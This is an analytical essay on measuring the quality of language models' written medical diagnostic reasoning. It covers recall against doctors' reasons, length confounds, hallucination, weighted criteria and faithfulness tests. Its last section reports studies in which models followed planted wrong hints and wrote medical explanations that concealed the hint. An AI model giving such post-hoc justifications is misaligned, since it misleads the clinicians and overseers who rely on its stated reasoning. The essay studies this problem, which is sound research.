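### Recall and accuracy at equal length

A partial correlation estimates how closely two quantities would be related if a third stayed fixed. Let *a* be the correlation between recall and accuracy (0.710), *b* the correlation between recall and length (0.790), and *x* the correlation between accuracy and length. The correlation between recall and accuracy at a fixed length is then

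(*a* − *bx*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *x*²))

Wu and colleagues don't report *x*, and they show the average length of each model's traces only as the size of a circle in a chart, without numbers. But *a* and *b* limit the values *x* can take, because two quantities that are both closely related to recall must be somewhat related to each other. *x* must lie within √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) of *ab*. That range is 0.56 ± 0.43, or about 0.13 to 0.99.

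| If accuracy and length correlate at | Recall and accuracy at fixed length correlate at |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 |

The published correlations are therefore compatible with either a strong relation between recall and accuracy at fixed length or no relation. With eight models, the correlation at fixed length would be significant at the 5% level only if it exceeded about 0.75, which would require *x* to be below about 0.35.

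Such a low value is quite possible. If DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B wrote the only long traces, *x* would be 0.23, because QwQ-32B ranks fifth of the eight models for ten-attempt accuracy. Controlling for length would then strengthen the correlation between recall and accuracy from 0.71 to 0.88. But this would be weak evidence in favor of recall, because the six models with short traces would be three small models before and after fine-tuning on case reports, and the fine-tuning raised both recall and accuracy in all three.

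Other medical results don't determine *x*, because *x* depends on which models are in the sample. Warner and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length usually did better than their ordinary counterparts, which would make *x* positive. Among the strongest models, however, GPT-5.2 used fewer than 500 tokens per question, while GLM-4.7, an open model, used more than 2,700 and did slightly worse. Eight average trace lengths would be enough to determine *x* for MedCaseReasoning.

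### Padding and thoroughness

Even with those lengths, how to interpret the partial correlation would depend on why some traces are longer. Length is a confounder if it correlates with recall and accuracy for separate reasons. For example, a developer might train a model on a lot of medicine and also train it to write long traces. The medical training would raise accuracy and the extra text would raise recall, so the two scores would correlate even if covering more reasons did not improve the diagnosis. Controlling for length would rightly remove that correlation.

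But length can also be part of good reasoning. In the invented case of the man with an aortic dissection, a model that considers a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung and a strained muscle needs more words than one that considers only a heart attack. If considering each of them helps prevent mistakes, more careful reasoning will produce longer traces, higher recall and better diagnoses. Comparing only traces of equal length would then mean comparing models that had considered about the same number of diseases, which would remove much of the difference in thoroughness that recall is supposed to detect.

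The formula gives the same result in both situations, so finding out what the extra words do requires reading the traces or experimenting with their length.

Some of the extra words in longer reasoning are probably repetition. *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning* (2025) describes a case in which a large Qwen3 model had to explain a patient's nerve damage. With no limit on its reasoning, the model went back and forth between diabetes and paraproteinaemia, an excess of an abnormal protein in the blood, and kept reconsidering the same evidence. It eventually reached the correct answer, paraproteinaemia, by noticing that the nerve damage had begun six months before the diabetes diagnosis, a point that could have fitted in one sentence. The repetition made the reasoning longer but would not have raised its recall, since each reference reason counts only once.

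Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured how much of a reasoning trace could be removed without losing the correct answer, though in mathematics rather than medicine. They took traces that had led to correct answers, stopped them at successive points and made the model answer immediately. On competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 could still answer correctly without the last 69% of its steps on average, and QwQ-32B without the last 91%.

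Zhai and colleagues attribute long reasoning to training that rewards correct answers regardless of length. They prove that, under such a reward, a model can always improve its expected score by continuing to reason. The proof assumes that further reasoning never undoes earlier progress, which is doubtful for real models. Still, this kind of training does not discourage padding, so differences in length between models may reflect their training as much as how carefully they reason about a case.

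### Long traces and wrong answers

Models that write longer traces can be more accurate than other models, even if each model is less accurate when its own traces are longer. Suppose Model P averages 300 words per trace and is right 30% of the time, while Model Q averages 1,500 words and is right 50% of the time. Q could still average 1,300 words when it is right and 1,700 when it is wrong. A reader should then choose Q, the model that writes more, but prefer the shorter of two attempts by Q at the same case.

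In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and found that it wrote much more when it was wrong. Its reasoning traces averaged 3,648 characters for the 93 correct answers and 8,118 for the seven wrong ones (*p* = 0.032). They suggest that long explanations may signal uncertainty and propose 5,000 characters as a practical threshold for trusting an answer.

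A threshold of 5,000 characters would produce many false alarms. If the lengths roughly follow a bell curve with the reported averages and spreads, about 24 of the 93 correct answers would exceed it, along with about five of the seven wrong ones. About five in six of the answers a doctor distrusted for their length would therefore be correct.

The seven errors also provide little evidence about diagnosis. In four of them, DeepSeek-R1 identified the condition correctly but chose the wrong treatment. In another, the model reached the correct option in its reasoning trace but gave a different one as its answer.

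The bigger limitation is that the right and wrong answers are to different questions. Harder questions could lead to both longer traces and more mistakes, even if the extra reasoning did no harm. The same problem affects a larger comparison, also in mathematics, in which Zhai and colleagues sorted 450 answers from each of four models into ten equal groups by length.

| Model | Accuracy, shortest tenth | Accuracy, best tenth | Accuracy, longest tenth |
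|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 44.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.4% | 91.1% | 24.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 93.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 100.0% | 84.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 performed best with reasoning traces of about 250 to 320 words and far worse with its longest ones, which averaged about 4,500 words. Qwen3's performance fell much less. Zhai and colleagues conclude that an unusually long trace is a sign of difficulty in the DeepSeek models but is normal for QwQ and Qwen3.

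A limit on trace length may explain part of the difference. The researchers report a maximum of 8,192 tokens per trace, but the longest tenth of Qwen3's traces averaged 8,898 words, which would not normally fit, so the limit evidently didn't apply to every model. If it did apply to the two DeepSeek models, some of their longest traces may have been cut off before reaching an answer and counted as wrong only for that reason. Warner and colleagues report a similar complication in medicine, where MiroThinker, one of the models with many very long wrong answers, reached their limit of about 32,000 tokens in 13% of its responses.

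The comparison also gives a reason to doubt that length alone determines recall. QwQ-32B averaged about 2,080 words on these problems, nearly twice DeepSeek-R1's 1,110, yet it covers fewer of the doctors' reasons on diagnostic cases. This assumes that QwQ-32B also writes more than DeepSeek-R1 on diagnostic cases.

Evidence from clinical tasks suggests that difficulty explains much of the relation between length and error. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) tested four models on the same items with and without written reasoning. Items that led to longer traces had lower scores even when the models answered them directly. The length of a trace can't have harmed an answer given without one, so those items must have been harder. But writing out the reasoning also lowered scores more on the items with longer traces, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

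Warner and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of length experimentally by varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which can be set to low, medium or high. Higher settings tend to produce longer traces. Accuracy rose with effort on nearly all of the medical benchmarks, but the same models wrote more on the questions they got wrong. The most likely explanation is that hard questions lead to long traces and that the extra reasoning helps, but not always enough to reach the right answer.

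Long reasoning can lead a model to a wrong answer on a question it would otherwise get right. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) examined 200 multiple-choice medical questions on which written reasoning made a model do worse. One question asked which of four drugs treats an acute attack of gout. Answering directly, the model correctly chose colchicine. When it reasoned first, it noted that colchicine works for acute attacks and that allopurinol is for long-term prevention, discussed side effects, and then chose allopurinol. The trace contains the decisive facts, so it would score well on recall despite the wrong answer.

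The paper classes 90.7% of these failures as verbose reasoning, although that can't be an exact share of 200 cases. Without the corresponding figure for questions where reasoning helped, the percentage doesn't show that verbosity caused the failures, since the successful traces may have been just as wordy.

### Several attempts at the same question

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, controlled for question difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question. They tested ten reasoning models on 300 mathematics questions and 198 science questions, none of them clinical cases, and generated 16 traces per question from each model. They subtracted the question's average length and average accuracy from each trace's values, then measured the correlation between the remaining differences in length and accuracy. They excluded questions that a model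 always or never got right.

For most of the models, shorter traces were more often correct in both subjects. This pattern was most consistent on the harder mathematics questions. On easier ones, longer traces sometimes did better.

This is much better evidence than a comparison across questions, but it doesn't prove that writing less would make a model more accurate. A model that happens to start with a good approach will finish sooner and is more likely to be right. Feng and colleagues also showed that choosing the shortest of 64 attempts usually beat choosing one at random. They treat this as causal evidence, but choosing between finished traces doesn't change how the model reasoned in any of them.

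In a further experiment, the researchers deleted abandoned lines of argument from traces that had led to wrong answers. When DeepSeek-R1 continued from the end of its first abandoned line, it reached a correct answer 20.9% of the time, compared with 29.4% when that line was deleted. Deleting the last abandoned line in a trace raised success from 9.7% to 23.8%. So mistaken lines of reasoning can mislead a model even after it has dropped them. The share of a trace's steps that belonged to abandoned lines also predicted errors better than the trace's length did.

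This finding may not carry over to diagnosis. In mathematics, an abandoned approach usually contributes nothing to the solution, but ruling out rival diseases is a large part of diagnosis, and most of the printed reference reasons do this. If considering and dropping a rival disease misled models in the same way, the text that raised a trace's recall would also make its diagnosis less likely to be right. Recall could then be higher on a model's wrong attempts than on its right ones.

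### Controlling for length

The most direct way to control for length is to ask every model for the same amount of reasoning, for example about 200 words. An upper limit isn't enough, because GPT-5.0's printed answers in *MedGuideX* were still far shorter than MedGuideX-9B's under the same limit. Cutting longer traces off at a fixed point would equalise length but penalise a model that began by restating the patient's history. A short account written on request may also omit reasons that appear in the model's full trace.

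Researchers could instead vary the reasoning length of a single model by running GPT-OSS on the same cases at each of its three effort settings and measuring recall and accuracy. If both scores rose with effort, the longer traces would probably contain useful reasoning. If recall rose while accuracy stayed the same, the extra text would cover more of the doctors' reasons without improving the diagnosis.

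Researchers could also account for length when comparing right and wrong attempts at the same case. They could apply Feng and colleagues' method to the ten attempts per case that Wu and colleagues collected, subtracting each case's average recall, length and correctness from each attempt's values. They could then check whether a model's correct attempts covered more reasons than its wrong attempts of similar length.

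Recall is unlikely to rise in a straight line with length, because the later sentences of a long trace add fewer new reasons. A plot of recall against length, with one point per trace, would therefore be more informative than a single correlation or a partial correlation. It would show how quickly recall rises and where it levels off. If a model's traces lay above the general curve, they would be covering more reasons than is typical for traces of that length.

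Some medical benchmarks simply subtract points for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies this method to HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that scores answers to health questions against physicians' criteria. For a score *s* between 0 and 1 and an answer of *ℓ* characters, the adjusted score is

*s* − *c*(*ℓ* − 2,000)

where *c* sets the size of the penalty. On HealthBench Professional, every 1,000 characters above 2,000 cost 2.94 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 67.9 to 62.4 before the adjustment but trailed it by 57.8 to 59.1 afterwards. The adjustments imply that Claude's answers averaged about 5,500 characters and GPT's about 3,100.

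A similar penalty could reverse the order of models on recall, but the right size would be hard to choose. On HealthBench Hard, the penalty for the same 1,000 characters is 7.84 points, more than two and a half times as large. The method also penalizes a useful argument as much as padding of the same length, and on HealthBench it counts only the length of the final answer, not the thinking before it. Fact density, the number of sound facts divided by the length, at least accounts for the content of the extra text.

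A baseline that only lists diseases would be easy to run and would test the judge directly. A model would name 20 diseases that could explain each case, without giving reasons, and the usual judge would score the list for recall. A second version could add a copy of the patient's findings, since the judge's instructions suggest that repeating a finding may be enough for a match. Neither text would contain any diagnostic argument, so their recall would measure how much credit a response can get without one.

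Researchers could then correct recall for the baseline in the same way that kappa corrects agreement for chance:

(recall − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the list scored 40%, DeepSeek-R1's corrected recall would fall from 64.2% to 40% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 45.1% to 9%, so the list alone could achieve most of Llama's recall. If the list scored only 5%, the corrected figures would be 62% and 42%, and naming many diseases would explain little of either model's recall.

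## What recall leaves out of reasoning quality

A trace can cover most of the doctors' reasons and still contain a dangerous mistake or omit the most important reason. Correcting recall for length or guesswork would make it a fairer measure of coverage, but would not solve either problem. The list of reasons is also an imperfect standard because it records how one group of doctors explained a case after they knew the answer.

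### False statements

The invented case of the man with chest pain has three reference reasons: sudden pain that reaches his back, a difference in blood pressure between his arms, and normal early tests that count against a heart attack. Suppose two more models diagnose aortic dissection.

| Model E | Model F |
|---|---|
| Sudden pain that reaches the back suggests dissection. | Sudden pain that reaches the back suggests dissection. |
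| So does the difference in blood pressure between the arms. | So does the difference in blood pressure between the arms. |
| A CT scan of the aorta will settle the question. | A chest X-ray will settle the question, because a dissection always shows on one. |
| Give no blood thinner before the scan. | If the X-ray is normal, treat him for a heart attack with a blood thinner. |

Both traces cover the first two reasons and omit the third, so each has a recall of 67%. But a chest X-ray can look normal in a patient with a dissection, so a doctor who followed Model F's plan might give that patient a blood thinner and cause fatal bleeding, even though the model had named the disease correctly.

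Reasoning precision would distinguish the two traces. All four of Model E's statements are sound, so its precision is 100%, while only two of Model F's four are sound, so its precision is 50%. However, adding six true but unimportant remarks would raise Model F's precision to 80% without making its plan any safer.

A trace can also match a reference reason but overstate it. A lenient judge would probably give credit for both "normal early tests make a heart attack less likely" and "normal early tests rule out a heart attack". Jiang and colleagues describe a study of 1,200 clinical documents in which models preserved the original level of diagnostic certainty less than half the time. Some "possible" findings became definite, and some definite ones became vague. In another study they describe, ten models answered 750 questions about how much a new piece of information should change a doctor's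 opinion of a diagnosis. The models chose the most extreme answers too often and the neutral one too rarely.

### Scoring coverage and errors separately

Some newer benchmarks score coverage and correctness separately. One is MedR-Bench, the set of cases used in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*. Its 1,453 cases, 957 on diagnosis and 496 on treatment, come from the same archive of case reports that Wu and colleagues used. It scores reasoning for completeness, factuality and efficiency. Completeness is the closest to recall, factuality measures whether the steps are true, and efficiency measures whether they add anything.

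Jiang and colleagues report that the models' individual reasoning steps on MedR-Bench were mostly accurate, but that the models omitted some critical steps. This partly supports using recall. If omissions are more common than false statements, a measure that detects only omissions still detects most errors, though it misses the false statements, which may be more dangerous.

*Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (Yang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) made a similar separation with newer models. Its benchmark, ClinMM-Bench, has 1,089 published cases with 3,760 medical images. The models received each case in parts over an average of about five rounds and could revise their diagnosis as they went.

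To score a model's reasoning, Yang and colleagues used a language model to break it into single facts, such as a positive result on one blood test. They did the same with the reasoning in the case report and compared the two lists. Fact recall is the share of the report's facts that also appear in the model's reasoning. Fact density is the share of facts in the model's reasoning that match the report, and hallucination is the share that the judge marked as false.

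The table shows five of the 15 models. GPT-5 ran at medium reasoning effort. Some averages are recalculated from the paper's scores for each medical specialty.

| Model | Fact recall | Hallucination (lower is better) | Fact density | Diagnostic accuracy (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.599 | 0.105 | 0.343 | 1.140 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.118 | 0.303 | 1.008 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.527 | 0.085 | 0.412 | 1.038 |
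| LLaMA-4-Scout | 0.418 | 0.132 | 0.431 | 0.713 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.381 | 0.174 | 0.353 | 0.485 |

A different model ranks first on each of the three reasoning scores. GPT-5 has the highest fact recall of the 15 models, and Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest rate of hallucination. LLaMA-4-Scout, an open model from Meta, has the highest fact density but ranks 13th for fact recall. Someone choosing between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro by recall alone would pick GPT-5 without learning that it makes false statements more often.

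Recall can also miss a real improvement in a model's reasoning. MedGemma-4B is Google's Gemma-3-4B with extra medical training. That training barely changed fact recall, which fell by 0.008, but it cut the hallucination score by 0.064, from about 0.24 to 0.17.

The paper defines hallucination as the share of a model's facts that the case report does not support. But the judge's instructions count a fact as a hallucination only if it is wrong or contradicts the report, not if the report merely omits it. The scores fit the instructions better than the definition. About 34% of GPT-5's facts matched the report and about 11% were hallucinations, so around 55% were neither.

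That 55% supports Wu and colleagues' decision not to measure precision against the doctors' list. GPT-5 would have scored 34% on that measure, even though the judge found fault with only about a tenth of its statements.

However, the hallucination scores are probably too low. The judge's instructions mention only the two lists of facts. If the judge wasn't given the patient's record or images, it could recognise an invented finding only if the finding was medically implausible or conflicted with the report. In one case, the model invented findings for a patient who had bled from a cavernoma, a cluster of abnormal blood vessels in the brain. It described cysts and the head of a tapeworm that were not in the images, and diagnosed a parasitic infection.

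### Reasons of unequal importance

Instead of counting every reference reason equally, researchers could give each one a weight and divide the total weight of the reasons a trace covers by the total weight of the whole list:

weighted recall = (*w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*m*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

Here *k* is the number of reasons, *w* is a reason's weight, and *m* is 1 if the trace covers the reason and 0 if it doesn't. When all the weights are equal, the formula gives ordinary recall for the case.

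For the man with the dissection, a cardiologist might give the difference between the arms a weight of 5, because few other causes of chest pain produce it. The normal early tests might get a weight of 1, because they are also common in the first hour of a heart attack.

| Reference reason | Weight | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden pain that reaches the back suggests dissection | 2 | Covered | Missed |
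| The difference between the arms suggests dissection | 5 | Missed | Covered |
| Normal early tests count against a heart attack | 1 | Covered | Missed |
| **Ordinary recall** | | **67%** | **33%** |
| **Weighted recall** | | **38%** | **63%** |

Model G scores twice as high as Model H when every finding counts equally. Weighting the findings by importance puts Model H well ahead, because it identified the most important one.

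*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) graded GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro using weights of this kind. Clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios from their own specialties and drafted an ideal answer to each. They divided those answers into 184 criteria, with weights from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). The criteria cover the whole response, including treatment and format, so the scores measure more than reasoning recall.

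| Weight | Number of criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3% | 34.1% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| 5 | 108 | 32.4% | 32.4% | 41.7% |

The three models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the critical ones. Ismail and colleagues call this an inversion of clinical priority. All three models missed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria.

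One of those misses shows that a decisive omission can barely lower the score when all criteria count equally. The patient had entered hospital with heart failure, and their level of BNP, a hormone that a strained heart releases, had since fallen from 1,240 to 680. This drop was evidence against the patient still being overloaded with fluid. All three models kept to the original explanation and failed to use the trend. The scenario has 25 criteria, so missing this one would lower an unweighted score by only 4 percentage points.

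The word "inversion" overstates the overall pattern. The high scores come from just ten criteria, which were probably mostly about presentation, since the models did almost perfectly on style and on following instructions. From weight 3 upwards, pass rates are low but don't fall steadily as weight increases. The evidence that the models handled format much better than medicine is stronger than the evidence that they did worst on the most important medicine.

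One scenario also accounts for much of the failure on critical criteria. The patient was pregnant with twins and had severe asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition with high blood pressure. All three models missed 33 of that scenario's 38 critical criteria. In the other four scenarios, all three missed 22 of 70, or 31%, compared with 51% across all five. Ismail and colleagues also kept only scenarios on which the models averaged below 60%, so the pass rates would be higher on ordinary cases.

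Weighting made little difference to the overall scores. With all 184 criteria counted equally, Claude met 45.1%, GPT 36.4% and Gemini 33.2%. With the weights, the scores were 42.7%, 34.1% and 31.4%. The order stayed the same because more than half of the criteria carry the maximum weight, and weights can change a comparison only if the people who assign them rate some reasons as unimportant.

Even with well-chosen weights, many small successes can make up for one critical failure. Suppose a list has ten reasons of weight 1 and one of weight 5. A trace that covers everything except the critical reason still scores 67%. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose capping the score of any trace that misses a safety-critical item. They also propose listing prohibited statements, which would penalise Model F for its advice about the X-ray. They have not yet built or tested a scoring system with these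 features.

A prohibited list could also help when the right decision is to do nothing. One of Ismail and colleagues' scenarios involves a patient with a ruptured aorta who needs a transfer to a hospital with vascular surgeons. The clinicians wanted the answer to say that staff should not attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stopped on the way, because survival would be very unlikely. None of the models said this. A measure that only counts the reasons present can't penalise a trace for recommending something it should have left out.

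Automatic scoring of weighted criteria seems feasible. The same three models, acting as judges, agreed with the clinicians on 92.8% to 94.6% of 552 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. The clinicians re-examined any decision that at least two of the models disagreed with, so some of this agreement may come from clinicians changing their minds. Assigning the weights is harder, because a clinician has to decide how much each reason matters in each case. Wu and colleagues' reference lists have no weights, so weighting recall on MedCaseReasoning would mean adding them.

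### Covering a list and getting it right

*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models address the right topics without getting the content right. It tested 11 models on 11 kinds of professional writing, including summaries of court cases, clinical notes and diagnoses with reasons. Experts designed or validated a checklist for each task, and each of the 1,050 samples had a human-written reference answer.

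Coverage in this study is the share of checklist items on which the model wrote something, whether or not it was correct. The models covered more than 67% of the items. Ruan and colleagues then compared what the model wrote for each item with the reference. Checklist recall is the share of items for which the model's text contained everything in the reference, and checklist precision is the share for which the reference contained everything in the model's text. The F1 score combines the two:

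F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of recall and precision. With a recall of 80% and a precision of 20%, F1 is 32%, whereas the ordinary average would be 50%.

The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an average F1 of only 26.8%. Jiang and colleagues report a best score of 33.4%, apparently from a later version of the study. Coverage and F1 had only a weak positive correlation overall, and the correlation was negative for summarising companies' environmental and social reports. Ruan and colleagues warn that an answer can seem reliable because it looks complete, even when much of its content is wrong.

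The models did better at diagnosis than the average suggests. On 100 medical cases, F1 ranged from 15.1% for Qwen2.5-7B to 46.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models are also old, and F1 is a harsh measure of correctness because a true detail that the reference lacks lowers precision as much as a false one. The ClinMM-Bench results suggest that such details are common, so an F1 of 26.8% doesn't mean that almost three quarters of the content was wrong.

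This study counts any text on the right topic as coverage. Reasoning recall is stricter, so we can't assume the weak correlation applies to it. Some of the risk remains, because a trace can still earn credit for a finding it explains wrongly.

In one of the failures that Yang and colleagues describe, the patient had tick-borne encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain. The model noted the fever, the raised number of white cells in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, the abnormal MRI scan and the positive antibody test, but it diagnosed a different disease, in which the immune system attacks the brain. If recall were scored against these four findings, the model would get full marks despite drawing the wrong conclusion from them.

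### One account of each case

Doctors write case reports after they know the diagnosis, often to show other doctors how to recognise it. They can leave out ideas they abandoned and reorder the remaining arguments. They may also add an alternative diagnosis they never seriously considered, because a reviewer or reader might ask about it. The reference reasons are therefore better evidence of how doctors justify a diagnosis than of how they reached it.

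Another doctor could reach the same diagnosis by a different route. One of the reference lists that Wu and colleagues print has three reasons for diagnosing a woman with abscesses in both Bartholin's glands, which lie on either side of the vaginal opening. A benign tumour such as a lipoma was unlikely because such tumours are usually solid and seldom involve infection. Imaging ruled out a cyst of the canal of Nuck, a rare developmental remnant in the groin. Imaging also showed that fluid had collected where the Bartholin's glands are.

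A doctor who saw the fluid in those places might diagnose the abscesses without mentioning lipomas or the canal of Nuck. Many colleagues would find that reasoning adequate, but its recall would be 33% because it contains only the last of the three reasons.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that diagnostic reasoning is inherently subjective and that recall measures how closely a model follows the reasoning observed across many clinicians, "rather than an absolute, single gold standard". This is a reasonable reading of a model's average score, because the cases come from more than 800 journals and any one group of doctors' preferences have little effect on the average.

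But the variety is between cases, and each case still has only one account, so a model loses credit whenever it takes a valid route that its doctors did not describe. Averaging over many cases also can't remove habits common to most case reports, such as discussing rare alternatives at length. A model that had learned the style of case reports would have an advantage over an equally good one that reasoned more like a doctor on a busy ward.

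Expert criteria can be just as open to dispute. In the pre-eclampsia scenario, Ismail and colleagues wanted the models to call labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, relatively contraindicated in asthma, meaning that doctors should weigh its benefits against the risk of narrowing the airways. The models failed the criterion because they called it contraindicated without qualification. The paper supports the criterion with a study in which 18.5% of women with both conditions received the drug intravenously during their hospital stay for delivery. This shows that some doctors accept the risk, but more than 80% of the women did not receive the drug that way. Some may not have needed it, but avoiding it doesn't look like an obvious error.

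Several doctors' independent accounts of each case would help. If a trace covered one of three reasons in one doctor's account and both reasons in another's, its recall would be 33% against the first and 100% against the second. Using the higher score would credit the model for following either line of reasoning. Pooling the two lists would be worse, because the model would lose points for not following both.

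Having other doctors reason through the cases would also show what a good score is. Wu and colleagues treat the highest recall they found, DeepSeek-R1's 64.2%, as a sign that models fall short of clinicians' reasoning. It is hard to know how far short they fall without a score for doctors who didn't write the report. Doctors often disagree even about simpler judgments. Ismail and colleagues cite an emergency medicine study in which physicians gave a final diagnosis exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. If doctors covered about 65% of one another's reasons, DeepSeek-R1's recall would be typical of a doctor's.

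### Experienced doctors and checklists

Research on medical education suggests that the best doctors might not have the highest recall. In *On the Origin of Intermediate Effects in Clinical Case Recall*, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993) had people at different stages of medical training read a case and then write down what they remembered. Those at an intermediate stage remembered more than both beginners and experts, but the difference disappeared when everyone had less time to read. Schmidt and Boshuizen propose that experts recalled less because experience packs detailed knowledge into broader concepts. An expert may think "sepsis", a severe reaction to infection, while a student works through the fever, the fast pulse and the low blood pressure one at a time.

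Hodges and colleagues (1999) found a similar problem with grading in *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise*. An OSCE is an exam in which candidates see actors playing patients. Experienced family doctors scored lower than residents and students on a checklist of what to cover in the interview, but higher when examiners rated the interview as a whole. The checklist rewarded thorough questioning, and the experienced doctors probably needed fewer questions.

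Reasoning recall is also a checklist, so it could undervalue a model that reaches a diagnosis in a few well-chosen steps. The parallel with the two education studies is limited, though. Schmidt and Boshuizen counted the facts that people remembered, and Hodges and colleagues' checklist covered the conduct of an interview. Neither measured, as reasoning recall does, the share of another doctor's reasons that appeared in a written argument. Case reports also spell out reasoning that an expert might normally compress, so experts who knew they were writing for publication might do well on recall.

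A model's short explanation is even weaker evidence of expertise than a doctor's. A doctor who skips a step can usually supply it when a colleague asks. A model may skip a step because its reasoning never included it, because its developer trained it to be brief, or because the step is in reasoning that the developer hides.

Unlike the experts, the strongest models on ClinMM-Bench do not cover less, though the benchmark is only a rough test of this. Across its 15 models, fact recall and diagnostic accuracy have a correlation of about 0.85, calculated from the published scores, and GPT-5 is first on both. Much of this correlation comes from the gap between the four proprietary systems and the 11 open models, but it is still about 0.57 among the open models alone. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the diagnoses, including their own, but a bias towards themselves could not explain the correlation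 among the open models.

Individual models can still resemble Hodges and colleagues' experienced doctors. LLaMA-4-Scout ranks sixth of the 15 models for diagnostic accuracy but 13th for fact recall, and its fact density is high, so an unusually large share of what it states matches the report. GPT-5.0 in *MedGuideX* is a similar case. The education studies are therefore a reason to be careful when comparing two models whose styles differ, but they don't show that recall generally penalises the better model.

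Overall ratings such as R-IDEA avoid some of the checklist's problems, because a rater can recognise a short argument as a good one, but they depend more on the rater's judgment. Jiang and colleagues report that raters using the original version of R-IDEA agreed only moderately, with intraclass correlations of 0.53 to 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement). The revised version reached 0.84 in a later study of doctors' admission notes. Its reliability for text written by language models is still unknown.

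Researchers could test whether recall has the same problem as the checklist. They could ask students, residents and experienced specialists to diagnose a sample of the MedCaseReasoning cases and write out their reasons, then score those reasons with the judge that scored the models. If the specialists made the most accurate diagnoses but had lower recall than the residents, a model's low recall would be weak evidence of poor reasoning.

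## Whether the written reasoning produced the diagnosis

A model's written reasoning can cover every reference reason and contain no false statements, yet have played no part in the diagnosis. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a question to an answer. Either the case shapes the written reasoning and the reasoning shapes the answer, or the model gets the answer directly from the case and the reasoning only justifies it. Both routes can produce the same text, which would get the same recall score either way.

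Researchers can easily provoke such justifications. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Without a hint, the models got 87% to 91% right. When the prompt included a hint naming a wrong option as correct, they chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations never did.

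When the hint was correct, Claude's accuracy rose from 89% to 100%, so the hint probably supplied the answer to about 11 questions. None of the explanations mentioned the hint. They gave only medical reasons, which could have matched a doctor's list perfectly.

### Two removal tests

Most questions come without a hint, so researchers need another way to find out what an answer depended on. They can delete a step from the reasoning and make the model answer from what remains, or delete a cited finding from the case and ask the question again. If the answer changes, the deleted text probably affected it.

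Suppose a model diagnoses aortic dissection in the invented man with chest pain, and its trace includes a sentence citing the difference in blood pressure between his arms. Deleting that sentence tests whether writing the finding down affected the diagnosis, while deleting the blood pressure readings from the case tests whether the finding itself did. The results can differ because the model may take the difference directly from the case.

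In that situation the sentence would not have helped produce the diagnosis, but it would not be misleading. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't produce the answer, and "unfaithful" only if it also misdescribes what did. Decorative reasoning can still help a doctor check a diagnosis.

### Removing findings from the case

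Afolabi and colleagues also ran a removal test on the same 100 questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps, and each step had to include an exact quotation from the question. The researchers blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only 10% to 12% of the removals changed the answer, depending on the model.

Jiang and colleagues describe this as redacting the reasoning steps, but the printed prompts show that they redacted the question. The result therefore concerns whether the cited evidence mattered, not whether the written steps did.

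The printed example also shows that blacking out a phrase can leave the finding in the text. A baby boy has repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder. The researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentions that he has been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections, so the model could use that finding just as well as before.

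On average, removals spoiled more answers than they corrected for ChatGPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Afolabi and colleagues conclude the opposite, which they take as a sign of unfaithful explanations, but they compare rates with different denominators. For ChatGPT-5, removals spoiled 5% of the right answers and corrected 31% of the wrong ones. It had 92 right answers and eight wrong ones, so an average round of removals spoiled about 4.6 answers and corrected about 2.5. The same calculation gives 9.5 spoiled and 2.0 corrected for Claude, and 8.0 and 2.4 for Gemini.

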